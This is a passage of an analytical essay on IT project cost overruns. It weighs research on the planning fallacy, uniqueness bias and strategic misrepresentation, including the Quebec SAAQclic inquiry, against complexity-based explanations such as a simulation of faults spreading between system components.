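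In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that managers make two opposite errors when they treat each decision as unique. Managers forecast too optimistically because they start from their plans, but they are also too cautious about risk because they forget that risks partly even out across many decisions. A company could therefore turn down too many projects and still expect too much of the ones it approves.

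In 2003 Lovallo and Kahneman widened the definition of the planning fallacy, which had covered underestimating how long a plan would take, to include underestimating its costs and risks and overestimating its benefits. The fallacy could then explain cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls together. McKinsey's *Better forecasting for large capital projects* describes the fallacy in similar terms, with managers "involuntarily" imagining success and overlooking what could go wrong.

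### Students who finish late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the classic experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In the first, they asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by that date. Their forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later (correlation 0.77).

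A second study, of 104 students, covered everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. Academic tasks took 10.7 days on average instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks took 9.2 instead of 5.0. The students had been about 70 to 74 percent sure of meeting their forecasts, but met only around 40 percent of them. Buehler and colleagues told some students in advance that they would check the accuracy of the forecasts. This made no difference, so the students probably weren't just trying to look efficient.

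Many of the academic tasks had a deadline, on average 12.9 days away. Students with deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0, nearly twice as long as forecast, yet four in five met the deadline. As with IT projects, the size of the overrun depends on the baseline. An approved IT budget may be more like the deadline than the students' own forecasts, particularly if it includes contingency.

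The researchers asked 78 other students to say their thoughts aloud while making such forecasts. About 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for finishing the task, 3 percent concerned problems that might come up, and only 1 percent concerned past problems. This is good support for Kahneman and Tversky's account. But students who mentioned their past experience were not significantly more likely to finish on time, and there were so few of them that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

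### Why remembering past delays was not enough

If people are too optimistic only because they forget to consult the past, reminding them should fix the problem. Buehler and colleagues tested this by asking 123 students, in three groups, to predict when they would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. The control group just made a forecast. The second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments and was told to keep this in mind. Before forecasting, the third group also recalled past assignments, worked out when they would finish the new one if they kept to their usual habits, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened.

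In a further experiment, 123 outside observers each predicted when one student from the control group would finish. Each observer knew the student's own forecast and had seen the student's thoughts about the task, past completion times, or both.

| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error, early or late (days) | Finished by the predicted time (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
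| Students, no reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29 |
| Students who recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38 |
| Students who tied the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60 |
| Outside observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68 |

Recalling the past did not significantly change the forecasts. Students in the second group had just reported usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but they still expected to finish this assignment much earlier. Buehler and colleagues think that people explain away their past delays. In the think-aloud study, students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own late work than for a friend's. An IT manager might likewise blame one overrun on a bankrupt supplier and the next on a change in the law. Both explanations may be true, but the next project will probably have its own problem.

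The third group's forecasts were right on average, and its students finished early about as often as late. Individually, the forecasts were no more accurate than the other groups'. Such forecasts would still help an organisation with many projects, because the errors would partly cancel out and the total would be about right, but they would not help the manager of a single project much.

It isn't clear that recalling the past helped the third group, either. Writing a story in which the assignment took longer may have been enough, and Buehler and colleagues did not test such a story on its own. If the students had relied entirely on what they remembered, they would have forecast finishing one day before the deadline. That would have been too pessimistic, because they finished about three days before a one-week deadline and five days before a two-week deadline.

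The outside observers were too pessimistic, by 1.7 days on average. About half of them mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 percent of the students, and they were roughly four times as likely as the students to mention possible obstacles. Even observers who had seen only the student's thoughts about the task predicted 8.0 days. The observers' average error was larger than the students', although the difference was not statistically significant, so an outside reviewer may correct a planner's optimism without making a better forecast.

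These experiments are better evidence about delays than about costs. A student who takes seven days to complete a one-hour assignment has mostly misjudged when the work would get done, not how much work there was. The cost of a software project depends mostly on the amount of work, so a team that starts a month late doesn't necessarily spend more. Lovallo and Kahneman's extension to costs is plausible, but the experiments don't test it.

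### Faulty memory

The psychologists Michael Roy and Nicholas Christenfeld have a different explanation. They think people do consult the past, but remember tasks as shorter than they were. In their 2008 paper, *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, they studied tasks lasting between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the length of tasks under two minutes and underestimate that of long ones, both when remembering and when predicting. One would expect this pattern if people base their forecasts on their memories.

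If memory is the problem, accurate records should help where recollection does not. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) tested this in three experiments, reported in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*. In the first two, students who were about to count paper or write an essay learned how long a similar task had taken them. In the third, people in places like fast food restaurants and video arcades learned the average time that others had needed. The information made forecasts more accurate in all three, whereas Buehler and colleagues had removed the bias without improving accuracy.

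The two explanations also differ on unfamiliar tasks. Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underestimate most when a task seems unique. But when students folded paper rabbits for the first time, they predicted 20 minutes for three rabbits and took 11. Students who had already made some tended to underestimate how long three more would take. This fits the memory account better, since beginners have no false memories to rely on. However, far more can go wrong when building a new kind of IT system than when folding paper in a quiet room.

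Experienced managers may ignore what they remember about how long their earlier projects took, as Buehler and colleagues found, or remember it wrongly. Both errors can occur together. An organisation can guard against both by consulting written records, which is safer than asking the managers.

### Managers who think their project is unique

Organisations usually make investment decisions in groups, but this may not reduce optimism. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2005 study by Buehler and others in which groups made more optimistic forecasts than individuals, apparently because they concentrated on planning for success. The paper is mainly about uniqueness bias, the tendency of managers to see their own project as one of a kind. Flyvbjerg and colleagues partly blame the project management profession, whose largest body, the Project Management Institute,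 includes the word "unique" in its definition of a project.

The team measured this belief in IT projects by asking the leaders of 219 completed projects to rate from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. All but six of the projects were private. The team had contacted 365 organisations, of which 34 had suitable records and would share them. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version of the study for managers, reports that 28 percent of the leaders gave a score of 7 or more.

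| Outcome | Projects with data | Link with the uniqueness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost overrun | 167 | About 5 percentage points more for each point on the scale |
| Chance of an overrun of 76 percent or more | 167 | 1 percent at a score of 1, 37 percent at a score of 10 |
| Schedule overrun | 108 | No significant link (p = 0.52) |
| Benefits | 38 | No significant link (p = 0.42) |

The fitted line for cost is

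actual cost / estimated cost = 0.89 + 0.049 × uniqueness score

It puts the average at 0.94 for projects with a score of 1 and 1.38 for those with a score of 10, a difference of about 45 percentage points. Based on the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 78 points. Even the higher average is no worse than the mean of 1.4 for private projects in the 2022 IT dataset.

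The 37 percent figure is less reliable. In the 2024 paper it is a prediction from a fitted curve, but the coefficients printed there give about 30 percent. The 2025 article presents 37 percent as the observed share of projects rated 10 that had an extreme overrun.

To check whether the projects were unique, the team compared the 59 that scored 7 or more with 6,219 others in a larger database. It found that every one had a similar project, earlier or simultaneous, in the same organisation or industry. Five, for instance, were bank projects to comply with new regulations, and every other bank in the same country was doing the same. A manager in the Czech Republic gave a 10 to the installation of a warehouse package that the company already ran in nearly 1,000 other places. The manager explained that it was the first installation in the country and that no local developers knew the software.

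Flyvbjerg admits he made the same mistake. A Swedish official asked him to help estimate the cost of closing the country's nuclear power stations, and he declined because there was hardly any data on such work. The official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges and railways as a minimum, reasoning that closing a nuclear plant would be at least as risky as building a road. Sweden adopted the approach.

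The check on the 59 projects supports the claim that managers overstate how unusual their projects are, but not the team's further conclusion that perceived and actual uniqueness are uncorrelated. The team did not check the projects with low scores, and if no project is truly unique, actual uniqueness doesn't vary and so can't be correlated with perceived uniqueness. Projects can also be unusual to different degrees. Replacing an old banking system has many precedents, but some old systems are much harder to replace than others.

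### What a survey after the fact can show

The leaders gave their scores after their projects had finished. Someone whose project cost twice its budget has a good reason to remember it as unlike any other, so the overrun may have caused the score. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede in the 2024 paper that they can't rule this out statistically, though they think it more likely that the belief comes first. The 2025 article for managers calls uniqueness bias "the cause of the overruns" without this caveat.

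Their main argument for this direction is that the scores also correlate with features other than cost, such as complex processing, unknowns in the design and shifting requirements. But the leaders described these features in the same interviews, so hindsight may have affected those answers too. Difficulty might also make projects both feel unique and run over budget. The team reports that these features had no significant effect on extreme overruns once it accounted for the uniqueness score. However, a fuller model in the paper's appendix also links extreme overruns to unknowns in the design, disagreement among stakeholders and, oddly, an effective sponsor. The team suggests that effective sponsors may keep projects going that others would have cancelled.

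Two other results fit poorly with the planning fallacy as an explanation. Kahneman and Tversky originally applied the idea to time, yet the study found almost no relation between uniqueness scores and delays. The interviews also covered whether anyone had compared the business case with a record of past projects, which is close to asking whether the planners took the outside view. The answer was not among the features most strongly linked to uniqueness scores, or in the final models of extreme overruns. A strong effect should have been at least partly visible in these results, although the study covered too few projects for them to refute the explanation.

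Managers may also call a project unique on purpose, because novelty attracts money. Leaders with higher scores were more likely to say that the original plan reflected political intent rather than the most likely outcome, and that the project would not have gone ahead if its real cost had been known. Some of the bias measured in the study may therefore be deliberate salesmanship.

A better test would be to collect managers' scores when the board approves a project and compare them with the overruns years later. This would remove the problem of hindsight, but managers might still be correctly recognising difficult projects.

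### Why IT might invite the fallacy

Software is intangible, which makes it harder to recognise similar projects. A new bridge clearly resembles older bridges of the same length. Two payroll systems may look alike to their users but differ greatly in the number of special pay rules and connections to other systems, so a manager can easily believe that no earlier system is comparable. Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing percentage overruns instead of costs. This allows comparisons between products built with different technologies, which may have little in common except the way people plan them.

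Vague goals could make planners more optimistic too. If a board approves "a modern customer service system", the estimator has to imagine what that means and will probably picture a system that works without much trouble. The approved estimate then leaves out exceptions that users mention only later. But it can be hard to tell this optimism from a change of scope, because a vague plan doesn't specify whether the original system included those exceptions.

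Poor records would make the problem worse under either psychological explanation, because planners would have only their memories to consult. Several organisations that the Oxford researchers asked for data had no records of past plans and results.

None of these features shows that optimism caused the overruns in IT. Flyvbjerg and colleagues come closest to testing this directly, because they compare a belief the managers held with the results of their projects. If planners neglect the past, they should also miss most of their estimates, as the students did. This fits IT schedules better than IT budgets, because the typical project finishes on budget. Having planners consult past projects as a remedy also partly tests the idea, and Jørgensen has run such an experiment with software professionals.

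## The view that promoters understate costs on purpose

Researchers call the deliberate understatement of costs strategic misrepresentation. The term also covers deliberately overstated benefits, and it applies to suppliers bidding for a contract as well as to officials seeking approval. Better records of past projects would help planners who honestly underestimate costs, but not those who already know the likely cost and report a lower one.

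### Why a low estimate can pay

Suppose two departments each want a system that would cost 100 and bring benefits of 110, and the finance ministry can afford only one. The first department reports a cost of 100 and the second reports 80. By these estimates, the second system returns 1.38 for each unit spent and the first only 1.10, so the ministry funds the second. Two years later, the second department has spent 60 and admits that it needs another 40. An unfinished system brings no benefits, so the ministry compares the remaining cost of 40 with benefits of 110 and approves the money.

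The ministry would pay even if the true cost were 150, because spending the remaining 90 would still bring benefits of 110. A ministry can therefore approve a project it should have rejected because the estimate was too low, and once it has spent enough, finishing the project makes sense.

Understating the cost pays for a promoter when

increase in the chance of approval × value of the project to the promoter > chance of being held to the estimate × penalty

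In IT projects, the expected penalty for understating costs is often small. The work takes years, and the people who made the estimate may have changed jobs by the end. Buyers also change their requirements along the way, which makes it hard to show that the original estimate was wrong from the start. A supplier who expects to charge for those changes has a similar reason to bid low. But a low winning bid can also be an honest mistake, because the supplier who most underestimates the cost is likely to win (the "winner's curse").

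### Telling a lie from a mistake

The size of an overrun doesn't show whether a department understated the cost on purpose or was too optimistic. If it estimates 80 and spends 100, the ratio of actual to estimated cost is 1.25 in either case.

The best evidence that promoters understated a cost on purpose is a private estimate higher than the one in the public business case, because an optimist would believe the public figure. But researchers rarely see private estimates. Concealment after approval is easier to find, but it is weaker evidence because a manager who made an honest mistake may also want to hide it.

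A promoter who understates costs on purpose should report a higher figure if someone will check it and punish a low one. When Buehler and colleagues told students that the accuracy of their forecasts would be checked, the forecasts stayed the same, which suggests that the students were sincere.

Flyvbjerg based his case for deception on a different prediction, that deliberate errors should persist even when better data become available. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest forecasters would err in both directions and learn from experience, so strategic misrepresentation was the best explanation.

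Seventy years of errors in the same direction suggest that promoters understate costs on purpose, but optimism would produce the same pattern. It can also persist despite experience, as it did among the students in the experiments, who hadn't learned from years of late essays. Choosing the projects that look cheapest, as in Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, would also keep producing overruns.

### What Quebec's insurance board believed and what it reported

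A public inquiry in Quebec found the stronger kind of evidence for an IT project. The Société de l'assurance automobile du Québec (SAAQ) is a state-owned corporation that licenses drivers, registers vehicles and compensates people injured on the roads. It replaced its ageing computer systems in a programme called CASA, which included SAAQclic, a website for the public. In March 2025 the provincial government appointed Judge Denis Gallant to investigate what had gone wrong. The inquiry, known by its French initials CESIS, held 75 days of hearings and heard about 130 witnesses, according to its *Rapport et recommandations* (2026).

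CESIS's *Sommaire* (2026), the official summary of the report, traces the programme to the 2000s, when the SAAQ realised that its systems were obsolete. In 2011, the SAAQ planned to renew them in separate blocks, mostly with software written in-house, for 364 million Canadian dollars over 11 years. Karl Malenfant became its head of IT in 2013, and the following year it began to consider a single integrated package instead. It assessed this option in talks with only one vendor, SAP, which estimated the whole job at 141 to 163 million dollars. The SAAQ itself estimated 269 million, with 225 million as the best case and 401 million as the worst.

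In April 2015 the SAAQ asked Quebec's Treasury Board, which oversees government spending, for permission to run an unusual kind of tender. The request gave a total cost of 200 million dollars over ten years. That was below even the best case in the SAAQ's own estimate, which covered only buying and installing the package. CESIS called the figure grossly and deliberately undervalued, and found that members of management knew it didn't reflect their real estimates.

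Development eventually cost 620 million dollars, more than twice even the 269 million that management had privately expected, and the SAAQ got less than it had planned. The inquiry found no sign that the SAAQ had checked SAP's figures, and thought SAP might have made its own product look cheap. Management therefore seems to have believed one estimate that was far too low and reported another that was lower still. This supports Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's complaint that the choice between error and lying is false.

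### From the contract to the launch

The SAAQ awarded the contract in 2017 to an alliance of SAP and the consultancy LGS/IBM. The budget was 661 million dollars, with 375 million for development and 286 million for ten years of running costs. The alliance's offer was 25 percent cheaper than the other finalist's by the measure used to choose the winner, mainly because it allowed for fewer hours of work. The selection committee warned the official responsible for contract rules about the reduced hours and the small contingency, but the warning never reached the chief executive or the board of directors.

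The supplier's price may also have been partly strategic. CESIS found that LGS/IBM had lowered it by assuming that more than 40 percent of its staff would work outside Quebec. LGS/IBM took the risk that the SAAQ would not tolerate this, but the SAAQ did. The inquiry also concluded that the alliance had underestimated how complex the work was, so its bid, like the SAAQ's estimates, may have reflected both strategy and error.

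The first major phase, which replaced the SAAQ's administrative systems, roughly kept to its budget. The second, which covered driving licences and vehicle registration, had problems almost immediately. The new software had to apply many complicated rules, most of which the SAAQ had never written down. In autumn 2018, specialists from IBM concluded that the phase would take nearly 2 million hours of work instead of the planned 880,000. By May 2020, estimates of the fees for outside professionals had risen from 101 million to 400 million dollars. The SAAQ and LGS/IBM settled their dispute over the extra cost that September. The SAAQ took on 231 million dollars of it, and the development budget rose to 682 million.

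The new systems opened to the public on 20 February 2023, after the SAAQ had closed most of its services for about three weeks. The website was slow or unavailable, and long queues formed at the service centres, where the SAAQ had to call in the police. Police forces couldn't access the SAAQ's records, which led to unjustified arrests. The government dismissed the chief executive in April. His predecessor, who led the SAAQ when it signed the contract, had retired a year before the launch.

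### How the SAAQ hid the increase

While these costs were rising, the SAAQ kept telling politicians that the programme was under control. In May 2020 it told a committee of Quebec's parliament that it had nothing to report about the contract, although it was in dispute with the alliance over an increase of 135 million dollars. After the settlement it measured progress against the new budget of 682 million rather than the original 375 million. The programme finished at 620 million, about 9 percent under the new budget, partly because the SAAQ cancelled the remaining phases. GAO had warned that agencies could use such budget resets to hide overruns.

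The SAAQ also paid for the extra development with money that the contract had reserved for running the systems later. The contract's total value therefore stayed at 458 million dollars, and the SAAQ could keep describing it as firm. When the money began to run out in November 2022, the SAAQ added 45.7 million dollars, or 9.97 percent of the original contract. Quebec's rules require an agency to publish an increase of more than 10 percent. CESIS found no rational reason for the amount other than avoiding publication.

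A few weeks before the launch, the SAAQ prepared a document for the transport minister that put the programme's cost at 458 million dollars. This was the original contract value, which left out the SAAQ's own staff and other internal costs. The real budget was 682 million, and internal messages showed that the SAAQ had deliberately given the lower figure. The inquiry concluded that management had knowingly lied to the government and parliament, especially between 2019 and 2023.

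Weak oversight made this easier. In 2014 the government had agreed to exempt the SAAQ from reporting large IT overruns to the province's chief information officer. Instead, the SAAQ had to report them to its own information officer, Malenfant, who also ran the programme. The inquiry found that the SAAQ had not misled anyone to get this exemption.

### An overrun of 245 million or 500 million

News reports have given two figures for the overrun, almost 500 million dollars and 245 million. The larger comes from the province's auditor general, the Vérificateur général du Québec (2025), which reported in February 2025 that the ten-year cost would rise from 638 million to at least 1.1 billion by 2027. The smaller matches the difference between the 375 million budgeted for development in 2017 and the 620 million spent.

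The SAAQ disputed part of the auditor's total. The SAAQ's *État d’évolution des coûts du développement et de l’exploitation* (2026) sets out both calculations, which include running costs, extra equipment and 41 million dollars for dealing with the crisis after the launch. The largest disagreement was over running costs because the auditor counted the full preliminary value of contracts that the SAAQ did not expect to use up. The inquiry's summary gives another total, based on an April 2025 estimate by the SAAQ.

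| What the comparison covers | Earlier figure (millions) | Later figure (millions) | Increase (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development only, from the 2017 budget | 375 | 620 | 245 | 1.65 |
| Ten-year cost, auditor general | 638.0 | 1,139.9 | 501.9 | 1.79 |
| Ten-year cost, SAAQ's reply to the auditor | 638.0 | 1,074.2 | 436.2 | 1.68 |
| Ten-year cost, SAAQ's April 2025 estimate | 661 | 955 | 294 | 1.44 |
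| Ten-year cost, from the 2015 request | 200 | 955 | 755 | 4.8 |

The first row is closest to how Flyvbjerg's group measures overruns, because it uses the budget at the time of the contract and excludes running costs. Correcting for inflation would probably lower the ratio to about 1.5. At that ratio, one of Canada's best-known IT scandals would be close to the threshold for a large overrun, and far below the average of 5.47 for IT projects above that threshold.

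Even this ratio compares two different systems. The 620 million dollars includes the systems for highway inspectors, which the SAAQ added in 2019, but not the replacement of its insurance systems, a phase it later dropped.

### Replies from those criticised

Malenfant rejects the inquiry's account. In *Déclaration sous serment de Karl Malenfant* (2025), a sworn statement made before the report came out, he denied that he had run the programme alone or without checks. He said the finance department had verified the financial information and the board of directors had chosen the format of the reports it received. One witness had said that staff put documents "through the dryer" before passing them on. Malenfant replied that this meant removing needless detail for executives, not hiding costs. He also said the contract's risk-sharing clause had made the alliance absorb nearly 100 million dollars.

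Part of this reply is consistent with the inquiry's findings. CESIS concluded that the board of directors had generally received enough information to do its job, and that the deception was aimed at ministers and parliament. *Quebec inquiry probes SAAQclic cost overruns, missteps in digital transition* (Recamara, 2025) reports that Malenfant told the inquiry he had assured ministers in 2021 and 2022 that the project was within budget. That was arguably true of the reset budget, but not of the original one.

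The SAAQ has accepted the findings. CTV News' *SAAQ apologizes, pledges to regain trust after Gallant report* quotes its statement that senior management had failed in its duty to inform elected officials and the public. Premier François Legault said his government first heard of the 1.1 billion dollars from the auditor general, but conceded that it could have been more suspicious. Former transport minister Geneviève Guilbault maintained that she learned of the overruns only in February 2025. The inquiry found that the SAAQ's chief executive had told her of plans to increase the contract at a meeting in June 2023, according to the same Canadian Press report, carried by CKOM. She said she had no specific memory of discussing costs at that meeting.

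The inquiry had no power to decide whether anyone was legally liable. In February 2026 the province's anti-corruption police were investigating, and paNOW's *Quebec auto board sorry for online platform boondoggle* (2026) reported that the government was considering legal action against individuals and firms.

### How much of the overrun the lies explain

The false figure of 200 million dollars from 2015 explains little of the overrun measured from 2017, because by then a budget of 375 million, taken from the winning bid, had replaced it. CESIS found that the government had otherwise received accurate information until 2019. The low figure may still have helped to get the tender approved, but nobody knows whether the Treasury Board would have refused a request with a figure of 269 million.

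The later lies came after the 2017 budget was set, so they can't explain why it was too low, but they may explain why the programme kept its original scope as its costs rose. If the government had known in 2020 that the development budget had gone from 375 million to 682 million dollars, it could have cut the programme back or stopped it. Such concealment might contribute to the extreme overruns in IT, where an owner has to keep paying long after the original business case no longer holds. The SAAQ's private and public figures in 2015 differed by a ratio of only about 1.35, so a lie told before approval would have to be much larger to produce a ratio of 5.

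### How common deliberate understatement is

One inquiry can't show how often promoters lie about costs. Quebec held 75 days of hearings on the SAAQ project because its launch had failed in public and its costs had become a scandal. Projects whose promoters understated costs but got lucky, or whose honest managers ran over budget, don't get that kind of investigation.

A wider review suggests that other public bodies in Quebec besides the SAAQ did this too. The Autorité des marchés publics, the province's procurement watchdog, studied 11 public digital projects from 2010 to 2025 for its *Veille sur les pratiques de réalisation et la performance des projets numériques* (2026). It found a marked tendency to underestimate costs and schedules, which it attributed to optimistic assumptions, vague requirements, little use of past data and uneven skill at estimating. It also said that in some cases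 organisations had set the figures too low on purpose to make approval easier. One project's authorised budget left out the costs of the organisation's own staff and of putting the system into use, although the rules required both.

The evidence from private companies is weaker. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' uniqueness survey, some leaders said that their project would not have gone ahead at its real cost. They were speaking after the fact, so their answers don't show whether somebody hid that cost or nobody knew it at the time.

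The typical IT project in the 2022 dataset did not go over budget, which is evidence against the idea that most promoters report less than they expect to spend. Budget cuts and dropped functions may hide some low estimates, but they would have to offset the understatement almost exactly to produce this result. Public projects overrun by more on average than private ones, which fits Flyvbjerg's view that deception increases with political pressure. The difference could also arise if governments find it harder to stop failing projects for other reasons.

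Auditors could measure deliberate understatement directly by drawing a random sample of approved projects, including those that finished on budget, and comparing the estimates in internal files with the figures sent to whoever approved the money. They would need access to drafts and emails, as the Quebec inquiry had.

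## The view that complexity causes the overruns, and how to tell it from bias

An auditor reviewing a failed IT project may find a careful plan that missed something, with no hidden estimate and little wishful thinking. For example, a team replacing a billing system might discover during testing that forty other programs read the old system's files. People who blame complexity think extreme overruns often start with surprises like this.

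Flyvbjerg and colleagues stated the idea most exactly in their 2022 study. They fitted a power law to IT costs and suggested that it could arise because the components of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one makes others more expensive too.

### How a fault spreads in the simulation

The team adapted a model of forest fires in which lightning strikes one patch at random and the fire spreads to any neighbouring patch that has trees. A strike on an isolated clump burns very little, but one in dense forest can burn most of it.

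In an IT system, the dependencies between components play the role of neighbouring trees. Some are unplanned and arise as developers respond to new requirements. The team cites earlier research that found that such dependencies cause delays and errors when developers test and integrate the components.

The simulated project has 300 components that should cost one unit each, so its budget is 300 units. The team based the number on a study that counted 273 applications in the investment banking division of a European bank. The computer links the components at random, in these proportions:

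| Other components linked to it | Number of components |
|---|---|
| 0 | 148 |
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 25 | 1 |
| 75 | 1 |

The last two rows imitate real companies, where a few systems have far more links than the rest.

Next, the computer picks one component at random and adds between 0.1 and 280 units to its cost, with every amount equally likely. It adds the same amount to the cost of every component linked to that one, directly or through other components. It then divides the total cost by 300 to get the ratio of actual to estimated cost. The team ran the simulation 5,000 times.

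The average starting fault adds 140 units. If it hits a component with no links, the project costs 440 units, a ratio of 1.47. If it reaches 60 components, the project costs 8,700 units, a ratio of 29.

The team fitted a power law to the 5,000 ratios and got a density exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 for real projects. It concluded that dependencies between components can help to produce the power law. One strength of the design is that the starting faults have no fat tail of their own. A fault confined to one component can't raise the ratio above 1.93, so any larger overrun must come from the dependencies.

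### Comparing simulated and real projects

Apart from the exponent, the simulated projects look little like the real ones.

| | Real projects | Simulated projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,677 | 5,000 |
| Share over budget (percent) | 40 | 100 |
| Median ratio of actual to estimated cost | 1.0 | At least 1.47 |
| Ratio at which the fitted tail begins | 2.0 | 28.7 |
| Density exponent | 2.3 | 2.5 |
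| p-value for the power law (Kolmogorov-Smirnov) | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Every simulated project overruns because the computer gives every project a fault. Half of those faults add 140 units or more, and spreading can only increase the total, so the median can't be below 1.47.

A bigger problem is that the simulation produces a power law only for projects that cost more than 28.7 times their estimates, a range that hardly any real project reaches. According to the curve fitted to the real data, only about 16 of the 4,677 projects, or 0.3 percent, exceeded that threshold. In the simulation, the tail contained an average of 881 of the 5,000 projects, or about 18 percent, when the team resampled its results.

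Even there, the fit is doubtful. The team accepts a power law with a p-value of 0.07, but the method it followed calls for rejecting one at 0.1 or below. The resampled exponents averaged 2.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so wide that the match with 2.3 could easily be chance.

Some of the extremes also come from the inputs. The team set the limit at 280 because that was the largest ratio in the real data, but that ratio was for a whole project, and the simulation applies it to a single component. The simulation also passes a fault along each link at full strength, which the team assumed for simplicity because it knew of no theory or data on the size of knock-on effects. If a fault of 100 units starts in the component with 75 links and spreads only to the components linked to it, the project costs about 26 times its budget. If each linked component overran by only 10 units, the ratio would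 be 3.8.

Making faults rarer in the simulation would correct the median but produce too few very large overruns. If only one simulated project in fifty had a fault, most would finish on budget, and the share above 28.7 would be about right. But at most 2 percent could cost more than twice their estimates, compared with 10.6 percent of real projects.

A typical project may not have 300 components either. Half of the real projects had estimates of 700,000 dollars or less, which would leave at most about 2,300 dollars per component. The project with the largest ratio in the data had a budget of 1,500 dollars. It is very unlikely to have contained a large network, though it may have been connected to one the owner already had.

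The simulation shows that spreading faults could produce extreme overruns, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this mechanism on real projects. They also suggest that managers' interventions may do little to contain overruns, because the simulation has no interventions and its results are "comparable" to those of real projects. That doesn't follow, because the simulated projects did far worse than the real ones.

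### Uncertainty and honest error

Peter Love of Curtin University in Australia and his co-authors Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto make a broader case that doesn't depend on faults spreading through a network. They mostly study transport and building projects. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) recounts that Love divides researchers into "evolution theorists", who think overruns come from scope changes as a project develops, and "psycho strategists" such as Flyvbjerg. Love does not deny that optimism and deception exist, but he thinks the evidence for them is weak and that they can't explain overruns on their own.

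The literature review in *Reference class forecasting* (2025), by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, sets out the rest of the argument. Projects are complex and uncertain, and people's ability to forecast is limited. Estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Groups estimate big projects, and their members may correct one another's biases. This last point is shaky, since at least one experiment found groups more optimistic than individuals.

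Some data fit this view. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, compares forecasts with outcomes in two sets of projects. One set showed little or no planning fallacy for cost or duration, and its small delays hardly varied with project size. If optimism were simply part of how people think, both sets should have shown it.

Honest errors in IT estimates are easy to imagine. Quebec's insurance board had never written down many of the rules that its new software had to apply. No estimator could have counted those rules from the documents, although an experienced one might have guessed that they existed.

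### Whether bias is the root cause

In their 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg and colleagues accepted that scope changes and complexity raise costs, but called them intermediate steps. They argued that planners know scope grows and still allow too little for it in project after project. In their account, bias leads planners to underestimate the scope, which then changes during the work and causes the cost overrun. Flyvbjerg repeated this argument, with the slogan "Your biggest risk is you," in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022).

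The argument is convincing for problems that occur on most projects, but less so for rare disasters. If scope usually grows by 20 percent, a planner who never allows for it has no excuse. But a planner may know that one project in ten will more than double in cost without knowing which one. Adding money for a disaster to all ten budgets would make nine of them far too high, so leaving it out of a single estimate is not necessarily bias.

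The bias explanation also risks being circular. A project that costs more than its estimate had, by definition, an estimate that was too low. If every low estimate counts as evidence of bias, no overrun could count against the explanation. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has accused behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a readiness to see bias where there is none. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* grants that he is right to ask for clearer concepts.

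Flyvbjerg and colleagues have a test that avoids circular reasoning, because honest errors alone should make estimates too high about as often as too low. In their transport data, 86 percent of projects went over budget, and they rejected the hypothesis of honest error with a p-value below 0.001. They also noted that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects in one of Love's own studies had overrun, even though Love measured from contract award, which usually gives lower overruns.

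Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wrote that no evidence supported claims of delusion and deception. The reply cites interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which forecasters said they had repeatedly revised their figures to satisfy their superiors. One had lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for an elected official who wanted a federal grant.

For transport, Flyvbjerg's side has the stronger argument. The test isn't conclusive, because honest errors can also be lopsided when estimators are asked for the most likely cost or when the lowest estimate is chosen. But uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the errors nearly always go in the same direction, so Love's explanation is incomplete without something like this.

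The two sides have since moved closer. In *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, Ika, Pinto and Love (2022) contrast the planning fallacy with the "Hiding Hand", the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that ignorance of the difficulties can be useful because people would otherwise never start projects whose problems they can in fact solve. They argue that bias and error together explain poor performance better than either alone. *Bias versus error* examines which of the two matters more, with a veterans' hospital in Colorado and a Paris concert hall as its main cases. Flyvbjerg's group still ranks bias above error.

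Chantal Cantarelli co-wrote the 2018 reply and is the first author of the 2025 review, which describes the science as "far from settled". The review isn't a neutral verdict, because Pinto is also one of its authors.

For IT, the best evidence that causes combine comes from Quebec's procurement watchdog, the Autorité des marchés publics. It found both honest and deliberate causes for low estimates, and it quotes a literature review that found IT projects rarely go wrong because of a single factor. That is probably true, but an explanation that combines causes is hard to test unless someone says how much each one contributes.

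### Explanations specific to IT

Optimism and honest error occur in every kind of project, so neither explains why IT has the fattest tail. In their 2025 comparison of 23 project types, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reviewed four explanations from earlier research and added two of their own. In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, a newsletter on government technology, Percival summarises how each is supposed to work.

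| Explanation | How it would raise costs |
|---|---|
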